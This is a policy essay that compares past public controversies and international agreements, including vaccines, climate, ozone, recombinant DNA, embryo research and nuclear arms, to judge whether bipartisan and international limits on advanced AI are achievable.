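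Merck, which makes the HPV vaccine Gardasil, chose to apply for a faster review that regulators reserve for treatments of serious diseases. The evidence of serious disease concerned cervical cancer, so in 2006 regulators approved the vaccine only for girls and women. The CDC recommended it for girls aged 11 and 12, and journalists asked whether it would encourage promiscuity.

Merck then campaigned for state legislatures to make the vaccine compulsory. It paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives knew for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion. It also gave money to Governor Rick Perry of Texas, who ordered vaccination for schoolgirls. When reporters discovered the payments, the Texas legislature cancelled the order and Merck ended its campaign. Dozens of states had considered a requirement, but only Virginia passed one that lasted, after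 Merck agreed to open a factory there.

Kahan (2013) describes these choices as profit-driven in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*. Merck wanted to establish Gardasil before a rival vaccine arrived. If it had waited about three years, regulators would have approved both vaccines for boys as well as girls, and health boards could have dealt with them quietly. The best evidence for this view is that groups on the religious right had promised not to oppose Gardasil's approval as long as vaccination stayed voluntary.

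An experiment by the same team supports part of the explanation. In *Who fears the HPV vaccine, who doesn't, and why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues had people read arguments from invented experts who seemed to hold particular values. Readers with different values moved further apart when an expert who shared their values argued for the side they already favoured and an expert with opposite values argued for the other. When the experts swapped sides, the division disappeared. People may well listen to an unwelcome argument if it comes from someone who shares their values.

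The controversy slowed HPV vaccination but did not stop it. By 2013, 33 percent of adolescent girls and 7 percent of boys had completed the course. *Going beyond the individual* puts the figure for all teenagers at 43 percent in 2016, and by 2025 the CDC counted 63 percent as up to date. Part of the increase occurred because children who start young now need two doses instead of three. HealthDay's *Trends Reported in Vaccination Coverage for Adolescents for 2025* reports that HPV coverage had not risen for four years, while coverage for two other teenage vaccines remained around 90 percent. Many states require those two for school, so HPV vaccination may lag more because it isn't mandated than because of what parents now believe.

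It is harder to blame the party gap in uptake on Merck's lobbying for state mandates. Teenagers in states that voted Democratic in 2012 were more likely to have had the HPV vaccine, but *The harmful effects of partisan polarization on health* reports the same pattern for the two other teenage vaccines, which had no such campaign. In the Netherlands, which had no such lobbying either, *Determinants of HPV-vaccination uptake and subgroups with a lower uptake* found that girls were less likely to be vaccinated in places that voted for Protestant or populist parties. Some Christian groups there object to the vaccine because the infection spreads through sex. That objection would have existed in America even if Merck had waited to seek mandates.

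Later events have also made hepatitis B a good test of Kahan's argument. From 2014 to 2024, measles vaccination was about 2 points lower in Republican states than in Democratic ones, but *Political polarization, educational attainment, and childhood vaccination coverage in the United States* found no significant gap for hepatitis B. Then Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a critic of vaccines, replaced the members of the CDC's advisory committee. In December 2025 the new members voted to stop recommending the vaccine for every newborn, and the agency adopted the change eleven days later, as POZ (2025) reported.

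KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* found that 13 percent of Republican parents had skipped or delayed the vaccine, compared with 3 percent of Democratic parents. Many of these parents must have decided before the committee's vote, so the vote can't be the whole cause. Most people still supported the vaccine, with 77 percent telling the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they would probably recommend it for a newborn in their household. Republicans also disagreed with one another. Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor, described patients who had become terribly ill after catching the virus at birth, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP nears schism over hepatitis B vaccinations*. Handling the vaccine quietly through the committee had kept it out of party politics for about three decades, but that worked only as long as politicians didn't interfere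 with the committee.

AI policy already looks more like the HPV vaccine campaign than the hepatitis B one. Companies pay for campaigns about state laws, and many people hear about AI risk from politicians and the reporters who cover them. There is no AI equivalent of the family doctor, an expert whom parents chose themselves and could ask in private.

### Climate change and the messenger

In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the evidence for human-caused warming had grown stronger, but only around four in ten Republicans said the effects had begun, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats.

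Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Democratic politicians unintentionally caused much of the Republican doubt about climate change. Once Democrats were the most prominent people warning about it, Republicans saw the cause as belonging to the other side and turned away from it. Party cues usually work by drawing supporters towards their own leaders.

To test this, Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism from 1986 to 2014, with quarterly figures from 2001. They used a computer program to track possible causes in news coverage, then compared their timing with changes in scepticism. Scepticism tended to rise after Democratic cues became more common, but a rise in scepticism did not predict more cues. They also ran an experiment in which nearly 3,000 adults read a statement about the scientific consensus along with a cue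 from a Democrat or a Republican. The results were consistent with the same explanation, according to Big Think.

The more familiar explanation is industry's influence. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies, among others, formed the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed binding cuts in emissions for more than a decade. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to persuade journalists and the public that climate science was uncertain. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank critical of mainstream environmentalism, objects that this explanation leaves out what conservatives mostly heard. It argues that coverage even in conservative news outlets was more mixed than people assume, and that warnings about climate change came overwhelmingly from politicians whom conservatives already opposed.

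The timing evidence suggests that politicians weren't merely following public opinion, but it can't rule out industry influence. A bill to cut emissions would prompt speeches from Democrats and advertising from oil companies in the same months, and either could make Republicans more sceptical. Industry may also have lobbied Republican politicians first. If that made it politically risky for them to support climate policy, Democrats would have become its main advocates, and their speeches would then have made Republican voters more sceptical. I think this combination is more likely than either explanation alone.

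Neither explanation accounts for the rise in concern among Democrats, which is the main reason the gap opened in the Gallup figures. Democrats were not reacting against Democratic leaders or believing the oil industry. It would explain this better if they were following their own leaders or the growing evidence. A campaign that stopped Republicans from becoming more sceptical would still have left a large gap.

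People who worry about AI noticed the parallel early. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a post on an AI safety forum after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed its first users, warned that forceful arguments could divide the public over AI as they had over climate change. It recommended humility, empathy and respect for the listener. This is sensible advice for a conversation, but if Merkley and Stecula are right, a warning from a Democrat may still put Republicans off, however humbly it is given, so campaigners need Republicans to deliver it too.

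Trump and Obama have already taken opposite sides on AI, as party leaders did on climate change. Climate campaigners could point to scientific agreement, but experts on AI differ widely on how likely a catastrophe is, so even a voter who listens only to scientists will hear several answers.

### Nuclear power

Cultural cognition can explain why an egalitarian fears a reactor more than an individualist does, but not why the whole country becomes more afraid. People's values hardly changed between 1978 and 1980, yet support for building more nuclear plants fell after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. It fell again after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986.

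Distrust of the people promoting nuclear power made the accidents more damaging. Until the mid-1970s, the federal Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, which was part of the reason Congress broke it up. When the Three Mile Island accident happened, the plant's owner initially played it down. Engineers learned only years later that about half the reactor's core had melted. Little radiation escaped, but people who had believed the early reassurances had reason to doubt any that followed.

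Opposition did produce some limits. In 1976, before either accident, California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The public's influence is easy to overstate, though, because American power companies had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Protesters opposed an industry that was already in financial trouble, while AI companies are attracting record investment.

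Nuclear power also divides the parties, but the divide hasn't developed as it did on climate. Republicans have long favoured nuclear power more than Democrats, yet Pew found that support for new plants grew in both parties between 2020 and 2025. Supporters of rival parties can evidently differ in how much they worry and still shift in the same direction in response to events. For winning both parties' support for a limit on a technology, the direction of change may matter more than the gap between them, as long as the less concerned party becomes worried enough.

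AI companies, like the nuclear industry, ask for trust while controlling most of the information about their own failures. But AI has had no accident that forced ordinary people to flee. The Hugging Face break-in caused no evacuation, whereas about 140,000 people left the area around Three Mile Island after the accident there.

### Genetically modified food

In a 2016 Pew survey of Americans, 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats said genetically modified food was worse for people's health than other food. The parties were this close even though the issue seems likely to divide them, since it involves large corporations, environmental risk and a dispute between many consumers and most scientists.

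One likely reason is that no national leader tied the issue to a party. Someone on the left could object to corporate control of seeds, and someone on the right could object to officials and scientists telling families what was safe, without hearing that the other side had taken up the cause. Cultural cognition would predict a clearer split, because individualists and egalitarians disagree about so many other products of industry. Merkley and Stecula's account of climate change fits better, since people can't react against the other party's leaders if those leaders say little.

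In Europe, public resistance to genetically modified crops led to joint limits on them. Shipments of modified soya began arriving in 1996, the year Britain admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Many Europeans had just learned not to trust official assurances about food. Supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own brands, and the European Union approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004. It adopted strict rules on labelling and tracing in 2003, and since 2015 its members have been able to ban the cultivation of EU-approved modified crops on their own territory.

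This is one of the clearer cases of public opinion helping to produce a limit that several countries accepted together. The EU's institutions also helped, by giving governments a place to block approvals and a way to bind one another. The limit didn't depend on the United States, which challenged the halt in approvals at the World Trade Organization. The United States won much of its case in 2006, but Europe kept its stricter system.

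American concern about genetically modified food was equally common in both parties, but it led to much less action. Vermont passed a law requiring labels on such food. In July 2016, weeks after the law took effect, Congress replaced it with a national standard that let companies put the information behind a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Members of both parties voted for the weaker rule. The lack of a party divide made it easier for Congress to act, but it also meant that neither party stood to gain by demanding a stronger rule.

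The fight over state AI laws is similar, with worry in both parties and an industry that would prefer one federal rule. But shoppers could refuse modified food, and supermarkets lost nothing by taking it off the shelf, so the market began to restrict it before the law did. Refusing to buy an AI product would not protect anyone from a loss of control over AI. Europe could also turn away an unapproved crop at its ports, whereas banning the sale of an AI system in Europe would not stop a company elsewhere from building it.

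## Technologies where opponents came to share an understanding

Europe could restrict genetically modified crops without American consent, but limits meant to prevent loss of control of AI would need the consent of the countries and companies most likely to refuse. In four earlier disputes, opponents came to accept a common rule or at least stopped fighting it. These cases can suggest how that happens, but not how often, because people remember them for ending in agreement.

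| | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Embryo research in Britain | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who disagreed | Chemical producers and some governments, with scientists and other governments | Biologists with one another, then a city with Harvard | People who thought embryos had full moral rights, with people who thought they had few | The United States and the Soviet Union |
| What changed minds | A measured hole and a market for substitutes | Precautions matched to estimated danger | Hope of preventing inherited disease | Disputed |
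| Who carried the message | Atmospheric scientists and diplomats | The researchers themselves | Scientists and affected families | Protesters, scientists and two leaders |
| What fixed the agreement | The Montreal Protocol | Funding rules and a city law | A 1990 Act and a licensing authority | A 1987 missile treaty |
| What it cost the losers | Little for the largest producers | Some delay and safer laboratories | Opponents lost the principle | Thousands of missiles, mostly Soviet |

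### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, called the theory unproven but promised to stop making CFCs if good evidence showed they were harmful. Many American shoppers stopped buying aerosol sprays without waiting for that evidence, and sales fell sharply. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays.

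European governments, protecting producers in Britain and France, resisted going much further. In March 1985 countries signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but not to any cuts. Two months later the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above one of its stations had fallen by about 40 percent since the mid-1970s. American satellite data confirmed the loss.

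CFC producers gave way for commercial as well as scientific reasons. In 1986 DuPont and the main American industry lobby accepted the idea of international limits because they expected stricter rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. DuPont also had the chemists to develop substitutes, which would cost more than CFCs and so would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so the company had little to lose.

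The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments signed it before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, while research planes were still collecting the evidence that would prove it. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

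The treaty, which every country eventually joined, gave governments a reason to take part, whatever they thought of the science. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later had to stop selling to them, so a country that stayed out to profit from CFCs would lose most of its customers. From 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs, which helped bring in China and India. Members could also speed up the cuts by a vote that bound all members, without ratifying a new treaty.

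The agreement survived later challenges. In 1995 House Republicans introduced bills to repeal or delay the American phase-out, but manufacturers had already switched to substitutes and the bills failed. In 2018 scientists noticed that one CFC was declining too slowly. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. This kind of cheating is hard to hide for long because the gas spreads through the global atmosphere.

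### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. Researchers generally complied, although nobody could punish them if they didn't.

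About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume experiments with recombinant DNA. Some, including James Watson, opposed restrictions. The participants reached agreement by sorting experiments according to their estimated danger and matching each class to a level of precaution, such as a sealed laboratory or bacteria too weak to survive outside one. Lawyers also warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into rules for the researchers it funded. It began to relax them two years later, as experiments went ahead without the feared harm.

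The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. Critics have long argued that this turned a question about what society should do with a new technology into one about laboratory safety, which biologists were best placed to answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private. The narrow agenda determined whose opinions counted, and it probably also made it easier to agree within four days.

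Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had more say. When Harvard planned a laboratory for gene-splicing work in 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci objected, and the city council paused the riskier experiments. The council appointed a board of residents that included a structural engineer, a doctor and a heating-oil dealer, but nobody who did the research. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the work proceed with more safeguards than the federal rules required, and the council wrote the recommendation into law. Like the scientists at Asilomar, the board dealt mainly with hazards to health. But it showed that people with no background in a technical subject could learn enough to set conditions that both the university and its critics could accept.

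### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain's dispute over embryo research was about morality, so more information could not have settled it. Some people thought a human embryo deserved full protection from conception, while others thought a cluster of cells had little moral status. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 the committee recommended allowing licensed research but making it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

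The first sign of the body's future axis appears at about that point, and after it an embryo can't normally split into twins. Warnock's committee wanted a definite limit, and days are easy to count. It didn't claim that the biology settled when a person begins. Under the rule, researchers could work on embryos, and people worried about the research had a limit that the law would enforce. Even so, three of the committee's 16 members rejected any research on embryos.

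Parliament took six years to agree. In February 1985, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped research on human embryos, but the bill's opponents used parliamentary procedure to block it. Scientists and families affected by inherited diseases then campaigned for the research. In April 1990, days after doctors announced the first pregnancies from embryos screened for such diseases, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow research on embryos up to 14 days old.

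Votes for research rose by 298, while votes against it fell by only 45, so most of the swing must have come from MPs who had not voted in 1985 or had not yet been elected. The campaign seems to have mobilised the undecided more than it converted opponents, many of whom obeyed the law but still thought it wrong.

The limit also did little to restrict researchers for decades, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2021 the main international society for stem cell research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited work, and in 2024 Britain's regulator recommended a 28-day limit. Supporters say a longer limit would let scientists study a period when many pregnancies fail. Critics reply that a limit hardly restrains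 research if it is extended as soon as scientists reach it.

Countries failed to agree on a treaty about a related subject, human cloning. Almost every government opposed cloning to produce a baby, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty to ban it. The United States and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research, which Britain allowed. Disagreement over research cloning blocked both bans, and the talks ended in 2005 with only a non-binding declaration.

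### Nuclear weapons and "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched "The Day After", a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Trippenbach and colleagues state that it affected both public opinion and policy. But researchers at George Washington University polled Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their views on nuclear policy. Some other studies found that viewers thought more about nuclear war, so the film may have drawn attention to the issue for a while without changing what people wanted done.

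Claims about the film's effect on leaders depend largely on President Reagan's diary. He saw the film in October 1983 and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". But in the same entry he concluded that America must keep a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war, which he already believed. In 1985 he and Gorbachev declared jointly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used almost the same words in a radio address in April 1982, 19 months before the broadcast, so the film can't have given him the idea.

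The campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons is a more likely example of public influence. It was growing quickly when Reagan gave that address, and in June 1982 it brought hundreds of thousands of people to New York's Central Park. But Reagan rejected a freeze and still won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported one.

Scientists gave both governments another reason to avoid war. In late 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter". Soviet researchers got similar results from their own model. If these results were right, a country that attacked first could ruin its own harvests even if the other side never fired back. Later models predicted milder cooling. Gorbachev said years later that the research had influenced him, but Soviet economic trouble and the Chernobyl accident pushed him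 in the same direction.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today’s AI Threat* argues that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war, because it could disrupt global systems through complex and uncertain chains of events. It warns that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. On this view, any estimate of the danger from AI will be open to dispute, as estimates of nuclear winter still are. But a disputed estimate can still be influential if each side's own scientists reach it independently.

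The 1985 statement removed no weapons, but a 1987 treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles and let each country's inspectors visit the other's bases. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. In January 2022 the leaders of five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated the statement that a nuclear war must never be fought, and seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. Rivals can evidently still share an understanding of a danger after losing the inspections and limits that made that understanding useful.

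### What happens when people deliberate

The Cambridge board had months to question experts, a chance most voters never get. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, tests what a whole population might think if it had a similar chance. Organisers survey a representative sample, then give participants balanced briefing materials, put them into small discussion groups and let them question experts who disagree with each other. Participants then retake the survey. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses such polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people, notes that the polls can bring the parties closer on complex policy questions, rather than on symbolic issues tied to identity.

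The largest American test on a divided subject was America in One Room: Climate and Energy. In 2021, 962 people talked in 104 online groups, with software managing the discussion, while a separate sample of 661 only answered the questionnaires. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) estimates the effect of deliberation by subtracting any change that happened without it:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

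The discussions had a significant effect on answers to 22 of the 27 questions that most divided the parties. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear plants. But most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas.

The design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. The control group had not agreed to spend hours discussing climate policy, and people who agree to that may be more open to changing their minds. The researchers also count the parties as less polarised if both end up on the same side of a question, even when the distance between them grows. For example, if Democrats moved from 7 to 10 on a ten-point scale of support and Republicans from 4 to 6, the gap would widen from 3 points to 4, but the change would still count as depolarisation.

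Deliberation may also improve how opponents see each other. After a later America in One Room event on democratic reform, the share of participants who said they respected the other side's point of view rose from 57 to 75 percent, according to Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*. The share rose from 49 to 73 percent among Democrats and from 73 to 84 percent among Republicans.

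It is less clear whether the changes last. The first America in One Room brought 523 voters to Dallas in September 2019. Over one weekend, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying for legal status fell from 79 to 40 percent. But ten months later, participants' positions across the most divisive issues had moved back enough that they no longer differed clearly from the control group's.

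The climate event seems to have had a more lasting effect on salience. A year later, participants who considered climate change important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, while there was almost no such link in the control group. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* attributes much of this to participants becoming more worried and better informed. That explanation assumes that nothing else made some people both more worried and more inclined to vote on climate, which the experiment could not guarantee.

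### Deliberation about AI

Organisers have begun to run similar events on AI, but mostly on questions other than loss of control. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law, which concerned software that helps make decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 people respectively. If about 80 of the 202 participants belonged to each party, any measured gap between the parties would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so an event this small could reliably detect only a large change.

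The following month, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed approval before completing an action. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies helped organise the forum. Its published findings cover how companies should design agents but not how capable agents should become, so it can be criticised on the same grounds as Asilomar.

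Learning about AI may also make people less worried. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises a controlled experiment by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues in which participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about specific cases. An earlier deliberation about chatbots in four countries also left more people with a positive view of AI. Deliberation about climate, by contrast, increased worry. Campaigners therefore can't assume that a better-informed public would demand a limit on AI, since that would depend on how convincing people found the evidence of danger.

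A Swiss assembly came closer to addressing control of AI. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, whose politics ranged from far left to far right, spent four days agreeing on 20 proposals. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and wanted to limit its power to make decisions by itself. Their proposals, most of which Switzerland could adopt on its own, included a federal AI office, labels for human-made work and help for people changing careers. In the survey the organisers used to recruit them, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but only 7 percent thought international organisations should have the main responsibility for governing it.

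The European Union has also tried deliberation across borders. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a panel of about 150 people from all 27 member states who agreed on 23 recommendations about democracy, with AI among the topics. The panel gave these to the European Commission, which can propose laws for the whole EU. A panel of Americans and Chinese would have no such body to advise.

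*Common Ground 2026* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) most directly measured support for a joint limit, in a survey where people read a briefing on each proposal without group discussion. In February 2026, 82 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans supported an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. That 4-point gap is far smaller than the partisan gaps on whether Washington is doing enough about AI. But the researchers mostly chose policies that earlier surveys had found popular in both parties, and they did not measure opinion before the briefing. The result shows agreement on the general idea of a treaty, before anyone has specified what the United States would have to give up.

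### Would these agreements transfer to AI?

Readings over Antarctica showed that the ozone layer was thinning, but no instrument can show a loss of control over AI approaching, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Still, the earlier agreements needed less certainty than people now tend to assume. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they had proof, the biologists at Asilomar sorted experiments by informed guesses, and Warnock's committee chose a limit counted in days because it couldn't measure moral status.

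A limit on the number of operations used to train a model could serve the same purpose. But researchers gave up nothing when Parliament adopted Warnock's fourteen-day limit on embryo research, whereas a cap as low as the one Scher and colleagues proposed would forbid training models like those already on sale. A higher cap would be easier to accept, but unlike the fourteen-day limit, it would protect people less and less as algorithms improved.

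Developers also lack an easy substitute. A refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, while a company that stops building more capable AI gives up what customers and investors are paying for. Producers said much the same about CFCs, and substitutes were not ready for many uses when governments signed the Protocol, but the prospect of rules helped create a market for them. Pachocki's thresholds could similarly make safety research valuable to developers who wanted to pass them. The comparison is limited, because chemists in 1986 already knew which compounds might replace CFCs, while nobody yet knows which methods would keep a much more capable AI under control.

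AI is also changing faster than these institutions did. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol, and twelve between the first birth from in vitro fertilisation and Britain's law. Restraint can come faster when a small group of researchers asks for it, as the 1974 pause on gene splicing shows. AI is similar in that few companies can train the most advanced models, but those companies would be risking billions of dollars of investment, while Berg and his colleagues were risking scientific prizes.

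Montreal's system of tightening limits by vote would help a treaty keep up with the technology. Deciding some questions in advance would help too. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that citizens' assemblies are too slow to diagnose a technical failure or choose the response to it. But they could decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, then judge afterwards whether officials complied. For instance, an assembly might agree in advance when the government could order a company to shut its systems down because of a runaway agent.

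The hardest objection to comparing AI with CFCs is that AI companies' profits depend more heavily on the product being regulated. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a huge chemical company, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. Still, chemical producers also seemed unwilling to accept international rules until they expected strict ones at home and wanted their foreign rivals to face the same ones. State laws in California, New York and Illinois could eventually put American AI companies in that position. So far, much of the industry has instead asked Congress to override such laws, but chemical companies also spent years fighting domestic rules before they supported international ones.

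A trade rule like the Montreal Protocol's might change the incentives of countries as well as companies. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out. But the United States already withholds many of its best chips from China, so it has less left to threaten to withhold. It could instead reward China for joining by offering access to more of these chips at sites open to inspectors. American officials would then have to accept a stronger Chinese AI industry in exchange for being able to check what it was building.
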